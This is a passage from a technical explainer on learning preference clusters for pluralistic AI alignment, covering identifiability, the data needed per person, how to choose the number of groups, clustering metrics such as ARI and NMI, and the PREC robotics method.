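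Nor does the adapted index settle the matter. By that measure SVSL-P was clearly the best in the firefighter task, at 0.03 against 0.074 for both rivals. Without the added 1, the averages in the table would give SVSL 0.52, SVSL-P 0.65 and PbMORL 1.16, and SVSL would come first with its two well-separated clusters and its useless policies. This is a point in favour of the change, but it also shows how much the ranking depends on the formula. (In the car task, the paper prints scores of 0.130 for PbMORL and 0.139 for SVSL, but its own averages imply about 0.107 and 0.218. SVSL-P's 0.088 is the best either way.)

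SVSL-P's policies were better than PbMORL's in the firefighter task, but the two methods performed similarly in the car task. There, PbMORL had a slightly higher hypervolume, and SVSL-P's advantage of 0.26 in maximum loss is small given that each method's results had a standard deviation of about 0.65 across runs. Hypervolume also doesn't show clearly whether a method serves different groups. It depends on the reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and when that point is well below the front, one good compromise accounts for most of the hypervolume. In the three-plan example, the balanced plan alone achieves 84% of the full hypervolume.

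Even the better policies were usually not quite optimal. In the firefighter task, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's cluster weights led to policies exactly on the true front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The small maximum loss suggests that most of the other policies were close to it.

### Four clusters for five planted groups

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the algorithm found four groups instead of five partly because of the task, in which different weights often produce very similar or identical preferences over the available trajectories. The conciseness figure supports this explanation, because the two most similar clusters disagreed on average on only 4.9% of comparisons, or about five of each person's 100 test questions. If the algorithm put a planted group of three people in a neighbouring cluster that disagreed with them on 4.9% of comparisons, representativeness would fall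 by only one percentage point.

Yet the researchers chose the five planted systems because each leads to a different point on the front. Merging two of them, as with Femi and Gil, gives at least one group a policy that is best for somebody else. The harm is probably small here, but the maximum loss of 0.17 doesn't guarantee that, because it was calculated as if everyone got the learned policy that suits them best, when in practice they get their cluster's policy.

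Conversely, the researchers confirm that some clusters with distinct preferences had the same policy, as Eva and Femi did. SVSL-P averaged 4.2 clusters per run, but their policies covered only 3.8 points on the learned front. The researchers ask whether the algorithm should merge clusters that share a policy. A designer might see no use in keeping them separate if the system will only ever carry out its best plan in this one environment. But if smoke blocks the balanced plan, Eva will want the rescue-first plan and Femi the methodical one.

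SVSL-P's results on the car task are harder to excuse. It found four to six clusters for 14 planted systems and got about 9% of test comparisons wrong. The paper criticizes SVSL for finding fewer clusters than required, and the same criticism applies to SVSL-P here. Some of the errors probably come from the grounding, since coherence for comfort was only 0.748, but the published results don't show how many.

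They also don't show which people were grouped together. Neither the paper nor its supplement scores the assignments, although the researchers knew every simulated person's planted group and could have used a standard index to compare the learned groups with the planted ones. Four clusters might mean that the algorithm merged two neighbouring groups and assigned everyone else correctly, or that it also split up people with identical weights. Representativeness can be high in both cases.

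### The number of questions

The published settings imply that SVSL-P used 1.32 million judged pairs of trajectories in the firefighter task. It collected answers 400 times, from 11 people each time, and each of them judged 300 pairs. That comes to 88,000 pairs per person, with three answers for each pair. At ten seconds an answer, each person would spend more than 700 hours on the task. The car task required about 27,000 pairs per person, with four answers for each pair.

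Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their method, SVSL-P, needs less intensive feedback than PbMORL. Its questions are of a less intensive kind, but it uses more of them. Its settings imply nearly 4 million judgements in the firefighter task, compared with about 1.5 million for PbMORL. These judgements come from simulated people, who don't have to be paid and, as far as the paper describes, make no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions.

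## How much data does it take to tell groups apart, and how many groups are there?

In the firefighter experiment, each simulated person judged about 88,000 pairs of trajectories. Placing people in groups takes far fewer answers if the developer already knows what each group prefers. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and on each of several questions, members of the first choose A with probability 0.8 and members of the second with probability 0.2. The developer puts everyone who mostly chooses A on these questions in the first group and everyone else in the second.

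| Disputed questions answered | People in the wrong cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

With three questions, the rule misplaces anyone who gives at least two untypical answers, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Questions on which the clusters agree don't help tell them apart. If only 30% of questions are disputed, a person has to answer about 17 random questions to get five disputed ones on average. Some people will get two and others eight, which raises the average error from 5.8% to 7.8%. A developer who knows which questions are disputed can ask only those.

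Milder disagreements require many more answers. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 60 disputed questions to reduce the error to 5.8%. In the Swiss train survey, only about four of a person's nine choices distinguished the two most similar value systems. If travellers followed their own value system 80% of the time on those choices, their answers would point to the wrong system for about one traveller in ten.

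All of this assumes that the learner has the right model for each cluster. Learning those models is harder, and impossible with some kinds of data, however much there is.

### What anonymous answers can't reveal

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that the spread of preferences in a population is not identifiable when each person makes only one comparison. In their model, a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

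Suppose half the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If the first half chooses answer A with probability p, the second half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so A wins 50% of the time overall. This holds for every pair of answers and any strength of preference. For example, if half of all people prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly, one comparison from each of a billion people would look the same as if nobody cared about length.

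Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result for the correlated probit model, which assumes that people's scores for the options follow a joint normal distribution. The scores can be correlated, for example when people who like one option tend to like another. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average scores and correlations produce the same pairwise choice rates. The problem also extends beyond pairwise choices. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, find that one-off choices from varying sets of products only partly determine how preference orderings are distributed when the products aren't described by their features.

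Chidambaram's example depends on groups with exactly opposite preferences, though. If there are finitely many types of people and the features vary freely, pairwise data determine each type's share minus the share of its exact opposite. A population in which 60% want short answers and 40% want candid ones is therefore identifiable in principle. In practice, identifying it would take a great deal of data, because the choice rates would differ only slightly from those a single Bradley–Terry model can produce.

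Other results use the Plackett–Luce model for mixtures in which every option has its own score and there are no features. This model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to its strength, then picks again from what remains. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that if people rank sets of at most l options, a mixture of K groups is not identifiable when K ≥ (l + 1)/2. So rankings of two or three options are not enough to identify every mixture of two groups, but the theorem does not rule out doing so with rankings of four.

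The proof constructs mixtures that can't be distinguished using the data, but such mixtures may be rare. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that two-group Plackett–Luce mixtures over four or more options are "generically" identifiable, meaning that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the parameter space. Outside those exceptions, the solution is unique except that the two groups can swap names. A mixture close to an exception could still need an enormous sample to identify, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns researchers to be very careful when interpreting the learned parameters.

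### Asking for the best of three

Adding a third option to a comparison can reveal opposed groups that pairs hide. Suppose half the population gives a long answer a score of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half gives the reverse scores. When people choose their favourite of the three, 44% pick the long answer, 44% the short one and 12% the medium one. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third of the choices.

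A population that disliked medium-length answers could also produce these figures, but in that population the long answer would beat the medium one in 79% of direct comparisons instead of tying with it, as it does here.

Chidambaram and colleagues take a general version of this result from econometrics. A 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues makes the distribution of weights identifiable from a single choice per person, if there are at least three options and the following conditions hold:

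- Extremely large weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it. Normal and uniform distributions qualify.
- The options' features can vary freely in every direction around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the options they see.

The last two conditions are demanding for chatbots. Developers can't produce a text with any combination of 4,096 features they like. If people write their own prompts, what they ask probably depends on what they value, which breaks the independence condition. The theorem also assumes infinitely many people and gives no sample size. (It doesn't contradict the result about rankings of three, because it ties all scores to a common set of features, so that different sets of options provide evidence about the same weights.)

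Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for their model, a number of three-way rankings proportional to n²/ε² is enough to estimate every average and correlation to within ε, where n is the number of options and logarithmic factors are ignored. They also prove that no method can improve much on this rate. But the bound includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of any three options. Three options have six orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound therefore shows how the data requirement grows, but not how many rankings to collect.

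To test whether triples help, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people who each had one of three personalities and answered one question, choosing between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities, each held by 30% of the population, had exactly opposite weights on five personality traits. The other 40% had the third personality. The researchers clustered the people with EM-DPO, which uses soft EM and trains one language model per cluster. For each personality, the table gives the accuracy of the model that suits it best.

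| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Triples raised accuracy for the two opposed personalities by 7 and 3 points and lowered it by 2 points for the third. Even with triples, accuracy for the opposed pair was about 18 points lower than with models trained on the true groups, so an identifiable mixture can still be hard to learn. The comparison also favours triples because choosing one option from three provides more information than choosing one from two, whether or not the groups are opposites. A fairer test would have given the pairwise learner more people.

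### Asking the same person again

Developers who have only pairwise comparisons can collect several from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if a person's comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features, and we know the probability of each choice, we can solve for that person's weights exactly. For a language model with 4,096 features, each person would have to make at least 4,096 different comparisons, and repeat each one many times for us to estimate the probabilities.

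Clustering needs much less data. The paper's abstract claims that pairwise comparisons are insufficient for any finite number of answers per person, but the proof covers only one answer each. Its counterexample fails if each person answers the same question twice, because a person's two answers would match more than half the time.

In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 people from four countries, each answering 32 questions drawn from opinion polls. Averaged over the countries, EM-DPO predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, compared with 74.0% for models trained using people's true countries and 73.0% for the pooled model. Clustering therefore recovered half of the possible gain, which was only one percentage point.

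Answers can also be linked across people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers comparisons that one member of every group has judged, and derives a loss that uses only those on which they all agree. In the earlier 60/40 example, a majority member and a minority member both choose A with probability 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.017 and both choose B with probability 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.147. The logarithm of the ratio is −2.16, which is the sum of the two groups' leads (1.73 − 3.89). The method recovers the unweighted average preference, but the developer must already know the groups to recruit one person from each.

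### Carelessness, indifference or disagreement?

People can split evenly on a question because they want different things, because they choose carelessly, or because they have no preference and the form makes them choose anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what data would distinguish these cases. They score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define three quantities for each question:

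- μ is the average answer.
- τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance, from person to person, of the answer each would give on average.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if people could say so.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. If A wins half the time, μ is zero, and τ and α can have any non-negative values that add up to at most 1. The same result could come from a population of people who choose at random (τ = 0, α = 0), one split into two firmly opposed halves (τ = 1, α = 0) or one of people with no preference at all (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer should ignore the disagreement in the first population, personalise for the second and perhaps ask the third a better question.

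A "no preference" button measures α directly. To measure τ, the developer asks some people the same question twice. Two answers from different people disagree more often than two from the same person, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two disagreement rates is τ/2. In the 60/40 example, the difference is 33 percentage points, so τ is 0.66.

The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their preferences. But someone who chose at random the first time may remember that choice and repeat it to be consistent, so the noise will look like a real preference. Asking again later, with the answers in swapped order, should reduce this problem.

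Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many answers are enough to classify a question reliably. With the values of τ and α from their simulation and a 5% chance of error, about 9,100 repeated pairs and 36,300 anonymous answers would be enough for one question. The simulation, which followed the theory's assumptions exactly, gave reliable results with 512 anonymous answers per question, at most 64 repeated pairs, and at most 64 answers where "no preference" was an option, so the calculated bounds are very cautious.

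Clusters exist only if the same people end up on the same side across multiple questions. A high τ on several questions doesn't establish this, because each question might divide people along a different line.

Carelessness can also create a false group in the middle. In the example at the start of this section, the clusters choose A on disputed questions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A careless person chooses A with probability 0.5, and so does a moderate who sees merit in both sides. If the algorithm can add a third cluster, it will put both kinds of people in it, and the developer may think the algorithm has found a group of moderates.

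The undisputed questions can separate moderates from people who answer at random. Suppose 12 of the 17 questions are undisputed, and attentive people give the usual answer to these 90% of the time. A moderate then has an 89% chance of giving the usual answer to at least ten of them, compared with 2% for someone choosing at random. Asking only disputed questions saves time but removes this check.

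### Pooling people with similar estimates

EM learns the groups and their models together. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, estimate each person's weights first and then look for people with similar ones. They work with a fixed dataset of pairwise comparisons and aim to choose well for one particular person. Their algorithm has four steps:

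1. Estimate each person's weights from that person's comparisons alone, and calculate a margin of error.
2. Connect two people if the distance between their estimates, plus at least the sum of their margins of error, is below a threshold γ̂.
3. Refit each person's weights using their own comparisons and those of everyone directly connected to them.
4. Choose the policy with the best score after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

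Ana might be connected to Ben, and Ben to Carla, without Ana being connected to Carla. The algorithm therefore produces overlapping neighbourhoods, not clusters in the usual sense. The developer doesn't have to specify K but does have to choose γ̂.

The margin of error depends on the kind of comparison a person has judged least. If someone has judged hundreds of pairs that differ in length but almost none that differ in candour, their weight on candour remains uncertain, and the algorithm is unlikely to connect them to anyone.

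The theory assumes that people in a cluster have identical weights and that weights in different clusters are at least a distance γ apart. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the reward that the person loses compared with their best policy is at most proportional to

√d (1 + γ̂ √N_W) / √λ

Here d is the number of weights, and N_W is the number of comparisons from people the algorithm wrongly connected to this person. λ measures how much information the pooled data contain about the least-covered direction. A higher threshold connects more people, which raises λ but may also raise N_W. The description of one experiment reverses this effect of the threshold, evidently by mistake. If γ̂ is no larger than γ, the algorithm makes no wrong connections and the second term disappears, but nobody knows γ for real people.

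The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose there are 40 people with only two weights each, and the accepted chance of failure is 5%. By the paper's formulas, a threshold that rules out wrong connections cannot connect two people until there are more than 5,000 comparisons from each, even when the clusters are as far apart as the theory allows and every comparison is as informative as possible.

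The experiments used far less data. The simulation had 40 people in eight clusters, with 768 weights and up to 1,000 comparisons per person. Liu and colleagues report that their method's loss was 95% lower than a pooled model's and 88% lower than with k-means, a standard clustering method. They set the number of k-means clusters to the square root of the number of people, which gives about six clusters for eight planted groups. Their method's loss was only 3.4% lower than with a separate model for each person. However, separate models did clearly worse when people had few comparisons and became competitive only with more than 800 per person.

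On the Reddit summaries, with about 40 annotators, the loss was near zero once each annotator had made about 400 comparisons, and it was 86% lower than with separate models. The best policy for real annotators is unknown, so Liu and colleagues measured the loss against a policy fitted to the full dataset. The near-zero loss therefore means that about 400 comparisons per annotator were enough to reproduce that fit, but it doesn't show that the method correctly predicted new choices.

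They also propose collecting extra judgments from the person of interest. At each step, the algorithm picks the pair of answers whose difference lies most in directions the data cover poorly. For the person who has judged only length, it would pick two answers of equal length that differ in candour. If just one direction lacks data, one such question can be as useful as d questions spread evenly over all directions, provided suitable answers exist.

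Starting from 20% of the data, adding 500 questions chosen this way led to a loss 57.5% lower than adding 500 random ones on the Reddit data, and 18.0% lower in the simulation. Choosing questions carefully is probably the easiest way to reduce the data needed from each person. A developer who only wants to place people in existing clusters could go further by choosing the questions on which those clusters disagree most.

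### A mixture without user labels

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. MiCRo, which Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, designed for such data, fits a mixture of K reward models in which the prompt x determines the weight of each model:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ fₖ(x) pₖ(A, B)

A neural network called the router computes the weights fₖ(x), and pₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability under model k. In the mixture likelihood for clustering people, all of a person's choices come from one cluster. Here each comparison has its own sum, so choices by the same person are not linked. The components are better understood as criteria that matter more for some prompts than for others, although Shen and colleagues call them subpopulations.

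Two of the training datasets came from HelpSteer2 and RPR, in which annotators had rated answers on several criteria. The researchers turned each criterion's ratings into separate comparisons, removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed, and mixed the rest. This left 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The disagreement in the data was therefore between criteria, and removing the unanimous pairs also removed the easiest way to detect careless ratings.

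Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem about the extra loss of a single Bradley–Terry model. If every group has at least a share ρ of the population for every prompt, the extra loss is at least 2ρK times the variance of the groups' choice probabilities. In the 60/40 example this is 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 0.172 = 0.28, and the actual figure is 0.40. (The paper averages each group's probabilities over pairs of answers before taking the variance. If both answers come independently from the same chatbot, every group's average is one half and the variance is zero, so the calculation here uses a single pair.)

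The comparison is with a learner given the group label for each choice. A mixture model without those labels also predicts 51.8% in the 60/40 example, so it does no better there than the pooled model. The mixture helps only if the context shows which component to use.

MiCRo's second stage supplies that context, such as an instruction from the user or information about them. For each new comparison, the algorithm multiplies each reward model's weight by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice and τ is a temperature setting, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then trains the router to predict the new weights from the prompt and context. If two models start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the actual choice, a τ of 1 makes their new weights 0.8 and 0.2, as in the E-step of EM. A smaller τ makes the weights change faster.

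Shen and colleagues report that the full system performs as well as fully supervised methods and methods that adapt to each user at test time. This is good evidence that developers can extract several useful criteria from anonymous data, but it isn't evidence that the annotators formed groups.

### Choosing the number of groups

EM-DPO and MiCRo both treat the number of groups, K, as a setting for the developer to tune. There may be no correct number, because preferences may vary continuously. Chidambaram and colleagues think this is most likely and defend discrete types as a standard approximation.

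Suppose the weight people place on thrift is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer divides them into K equal intervals. The average distance between a person and the centre of their group is 1/(4K), which is 0.25 for one group, 0.125 for two and 0.083 for three. The fit improves with every added group, so there is no natural place to stop. Halving the distance takes twice as many groups for one weight, four times as many for two independent weights and 65,536 times as many for 16.

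To choose the number of groups, K, by **held-out likelihood**, the developer hides some of each person's answers, assigns people to groups using the rest, and picks the K that gives the hidden answers the highest probability. This assumes that the hidden questions resemble the ones the system will face and aren't rewordings of the training questions. The method penalises groups that arose by chance, and unlike many methods it can select a K of one. If preferences vary continuously, it balances finer groups against having less data for each. When people differ on a single, evenly spread weight, the best K grows roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so sampling eight times as many people from the same population would yield twice as many "groups". A K that keeps rising as the sample grows is therefore a warning sign that the groups may be divisions of a continuum.

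Information criteria can be used to choose the number of clusters without held-out data. They subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The penalty is 1 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and half the natural logarithm of the sample size under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A cluster with 16 weights and a population share adds 17 parameters, so adding it improves the AIC score if the log-likelihood rises by more than 17. With 1,000 people who make ten comparisons each, BIC requires a rise of about 59 if the sample size is the number of people, or about 78 if it is the number of comparisons.

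The theory behind these penalties assumes that the data can determine every parameter, but they can't determine the weights of an unnecessary cluster. The criteria are also useless when each cluster is a large neural network. Predicting 10,000 choices by coin toss gives a log-likelihood of −6,931, and no model can raise that above zero, so adding a cluster with a million parameters could never improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. If preferences vary continuously across the population, both criteria tend to add clusters as the amount of data grows.

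A separation index, such as the one in the Swiss study, relies on real groups having gaps between them. When the evenly spread weight is divided into K clusters, neighbouring centres are 1/K apart and the average spread within a cluster is 1/(4K), so the ratio is 4 for every K. If random errors add a constant amount to the spread, the ratio is highest at two, the smallest K that the index can assess. A best score at two clusters, as in the Swiss study, is therefore weak evidence for two groups, since we would expect the same result from a population with no groups.

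Choi and Kim's Bayesian method for inverse reinforcement learning uses a Dirichlet-process prior. Each person joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a setting called the concentration. The developer chooses the concentration instead of the number of clusters, K, but the concentration strongly affects K. With a concentration of 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 6.5 for 388 people and 9.8 for 10,000, before anyone has answered a question. If preferences vary continuously, the method will keep dividing the population as more people join, often into a few large clusters and many tiny ones.

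Counting the clusters still in use is not a reliable substitute for any of these methods. MiCRo's loss includes a term that pushes the router towards equal weights, so all K reward models tend to stay in use even if fewer would fit the data equally well.

In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, the economist Annie Liang (2016) assumes that people follow a small number of preferences but sometimes choose carelessly. She looks for an explanation that uses few preferences and leaves few choices unexplained, and proves that minimising both together can recover the true number of preferences exactly. The result doesn't apply to a population whose preferences vary continuously, because there is no small number to recover.

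Liu and colleagues' threshold works better when variation is gradual. If everyone's weights differ slightly, each person is technically a separate cluster, but the algorithm can still pool data from people whose weights are close, though this introduces some bias. Economists' mixed logit models go further and fit a continuous distribution of weights. Comparing how well a mixed logit model and a clustered model predict hidden answers would directly test whether the groups are more than a convenient division.

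A company can set K to the number of models it can afford to maintain, such as three chatbots. This choice assumes nothing about how many groups exist, so it is as reasonable for a continuous population as for one with separate groups. A clothing company can likewise sell three sizes without believing that there are three kinds of body. The chatbot company still has to check, on hidden answers, that three models serve people enough better than one or two to justify the cost. The choice becomes a mistake only if the company later cites its three clusters as evidence that its users hold three sets of values.

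## How is a clustering checked against groups that are known?

Researchers can test a clustering algorithm on simulated people whose groups they have defined. The algorithm clusters these people by their choices, and researchers can then check whether it groups the right people together, how closely it estimates the weight each group gives to each value, or how accurately it predicts people's choices in comparisons it hasn't seen. An algorithm can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that it "recovered the groups" is ambiguous unless researchers specify which measure they used.

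### Membership, weights and new choices

A few misplaced people do little harm to a cluster's model. Suppose a cluster contains 48 people who choose the short answer 80% of the time and two outsiders who choose it 20% of the time. The outsiders lower the overall rate to 77.6% and the short answer's lead in Bradley–Terry score from 1.39 to 1.24. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, the fitted scores stay close to the cluster's true ones even if a few users are in the wrong cluster.

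The learned weights can also be wrong even when everything else is correct, because they depend on the scale of the grounding. Researchers have to put the learned and planted weights on the same scale before comparing them.

Assigning everyone to the correct group does not guarantee good predictions. Models that Chidambaram and colleagues trained on the true groups still got about a quarter of choices wrong.

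### Measuring agreement with planted groups

An algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily. If it puts everybody in the right group but calls the first group "cluster 2" and the second "cluster 1", a naive comparison of labels gives an accuracy of zero. *Matched accuracy* avoids this by trying every way of pairing clusters with planted groups and keeping the best:

matched accuracy = max over π of (1/N) Σᵢ 1[gᵢ = π(cᵢ)]

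Here gᵢ is person i's planted group, cᵢ is their cluster, π is a pairing of clusters with groups, and the bracket is 1 when π pairs cᵢ with gᵢ and 0 otherwise. Ten clusters can be paired with ten groups in over 3.6 million ways, so researchers usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. *RHEA* (2026), a paper on clustering network nodes, uses this procedure.

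The *Rand index* needs no matching because it looks at pairs of people. It is the share of pairs on which the clustering and the planted groups agree, either by putting both people together or by keeping them apart. Its weakness is that even a random clustering agrees on many pairs. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for this:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs of people grouped together in both the clustering and the planted groups. E is the S we would expect if we shuffled people at random while keeping the cluster sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs together in the clustering and the number together in the planted groups. An ARI of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

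*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much a person's cluster reveals about their planted group:

NMI = 2 I(G; C) / (H(G) + H(C))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which group or cluster a randomly chosen person belongs to. I is mutual information, which measures how much learning the person's cluster reduces the uncertainty about their group. Like the Rand index, NMI does not depend on what the clusters are named.

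If an algorithm clusters ten people from two planted groups of five and misplaces one person from each group, each cluster has four members of one group and one of the other, so matched accuracy is 80%. Ten people form 45 pairs. Of these, 12 are together in both the clustering and the planted groups, and 17 are apart in both, so the Rand index is (12 + 17) / 45 = 0.64. There are 20 pairs within the planted groups and 20 within the clusters, so E is 20 × 20 / 45 = 8.9 and M is 20. The ARI is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

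For NMI, the uncertainty about a person's group starts at one bit because the odds are 50:50. Learning the person's cluster changes the odds to 80:20 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the NMI is also 0.28. The next table compares this clustering with some useless ones.

| Clustering of the ten people | Matched accuracy | Rand index | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person from each group misplaced | 80% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
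| Random split into two fives (average) | 64% | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Everyone in one cluster | 50% | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everyone in a cluster of their own | 20% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

If ten people belong to two known groups of five, a random split into two clusters of five has an average matched accuracy of 64% and reaches at least 80% about one time in five, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Matched accuracy is even more misleading when the groups are unequal. If nine of the ten people belong to one group, putting everybody in one cluster gives an accuracy of 90% but an ARI of zero.

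The last row shows the main problem with NMI: putting each person in their own cluster scores higher than a clustering that is mostly right, because knowing exactly who someone is reveals their group. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that NMI tends to rise with the number of clusters. It says this can be safely ignored with more than a thousand samples and fewer than ten clusters, and recommends an adjusted index for smaller samples. Many of the simulations in this literature have between 15 and 60 people, so the ARI is a better choice for them. An adjusted version of mutual information also exists. The ARI corrects for the average effect of chance, but an individual result can still be a fluke. With ten people, an ARI of 0.28 is just as likely to be a fluke as the 80% for the same clustering.

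Scikit-learn also computes two scores that help show whether a clustering merges whole groups or mixes up their members. Homogeneity is 1 if each cluster contains members of only one group, and completeness is 1 if each group is entirely in one cluster. These scores would have been useful for the simulated firefighters of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, where the algorithm usually found four clusters for five planted groups. If it merged two groups of three people and placed everyone else correctly, matched accuracy would be 80%, as in the example above, but completeness would be 1 and the ARI would be 0.72.

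For comparison, *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) reports average ARIs of 0.79 and 0.85 in two simulated scenarios with 100 people and three planted groups. A Mallows model describes a group by a consensus ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. With three equal groups and evenly spread errors, an ARI of 0.79 would mean that about 93% of people were in the right cluster. The method estimated the number of clusters, but an ordinary mixture model given the correct number did no better. The averages cover 26 of the 30 datasets in the first scenario and 28 of 30 in the second, so they may slightly overstate how well the groups were recovered.

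### Better predictions from imperfect groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report figures for both group membership and predictions. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed and one technical, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts. The researchers represented each rater by the average embedding and length of the answers that rater had preferred, clustered the raters with k-means, and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster.

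The adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.443. If the errors were spread evenly, about 47 of the 60 raters were in the right cluster. The clustering was still useful even though it misplaced perhaps a fifth of the raters, because the reward models predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a pooled model.

The comparison favors clustering because this pooled model did worse than random guessing. It is also unclear how the researchers assigned the held-out raters to clusters. The algorithm clusters people by the answers they prefer, so if it used the test choices to assign these raters, it already had access to part of what it was supposed to predict.

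### Scores based on distance

Two other common scores measure how compact and well separated the clusters are. For each person, the *silhouette* compares a, their average distance from the other members of their cluster, with b, their average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a clustering is the average over people. It ranges from −1 to 1, and values around zero mean that the clusters overlap. The *Calinski–Harabasz score* uses squared distances:

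Calinski–Harabasz = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (N − K)]

B measures how far the clusters' centres are from the centre of the whole population, with each cluster weighted by its number of members. W measures how far people are from the centre of their own cluster. A higher score is better, and there is no upper limit.

Neither score uses planted groups, and both are meant for data whose true labels are unknown, according to scikit-learn. The distances normally come from the same data that the algorithm clustered. Gopinadh and colleagues used distances between the embeddings they had clustered and got a silhouette of only 0.199, although the clusters were useful.

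In a simulation, researchers can instead measure distances between people's true weights. An algorithm then scores well only if people in the same cluster have similar priorities, so it can't succeed just by finding a representation in which its own clusters look tidy. But the scores measure similarity of weights, which can differ from similarity of choices.

The four train travellers show how large the difference can be. Their weights on speed were 0.6 for Ana, 0.9 for Ben, 0.7 for Carla and 0.1 for Dan. Grouping them by the train they chose puts Ana with Dan and Ben with Carla, which gives a silhouette of 0.19 and a Calinski–Harabasz score of 2.8. Grouping Ana, Ben and Carla together and leaving Dan on his own raises the scores to 0.51 and 12.9 (with Dan's silhouette set to zero, the usual convention for a cluster of one). Yet a model that used the three travellers' average weights would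 choose the wrong train for Ana.

### PREC: a few policies for many robot users

The most detailed test of this kind comes from *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, which presents a method called PREC (preference-based reward clustering). *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* describes the same method.

PREC is intended for devices such as powered exoskeletons, which support a user's leg movements. In the United States, the medical versions need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company could hardly do all this for every user's own policy, so with PREC it chooses a number of policies, K, that it can manage.

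Users watch short clips of movement and label each one good or bad, rather than comparing two options. Different users can label different clips. PREC then works in three stages.

PREC begins by training an encoder, a neural network that turns the robot's state and action at each moment into 128 numbers. The encoder learns by predicting how the state will change next. This requires recordings of movement but no labels, so PREC can use everyone's clips, and mistakes in users' labels don't affect the encoder. PREC then freezes the encoder, as Park and colleagues did with their shared representation, although theirs learned from people's choices.

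Next, PREC learns one small reward model per cluster on top of the encoder. The probability that a member of cluster k labels a clip "good" is

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−Rₖ)

where Rₖ is the average reward that cluster k's model gives to the moments in the clip. PREC finds the clusters and their reward models together, using a variant of EM.

Finally, it trains one policy per cluster with implicit Q-learning, which learns entirely from recorded movements, so nobody has to wear or stand next to a robot while it learns by trial and error.

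### How leaky EM works

The E-step is the same as in hard EM, with cluster sizes included. The difference is in the M-step, where each person's labels also count a little towards the other clusters:

ωᵢₖ = 1 if person i is in cluster k, and ν otherwise

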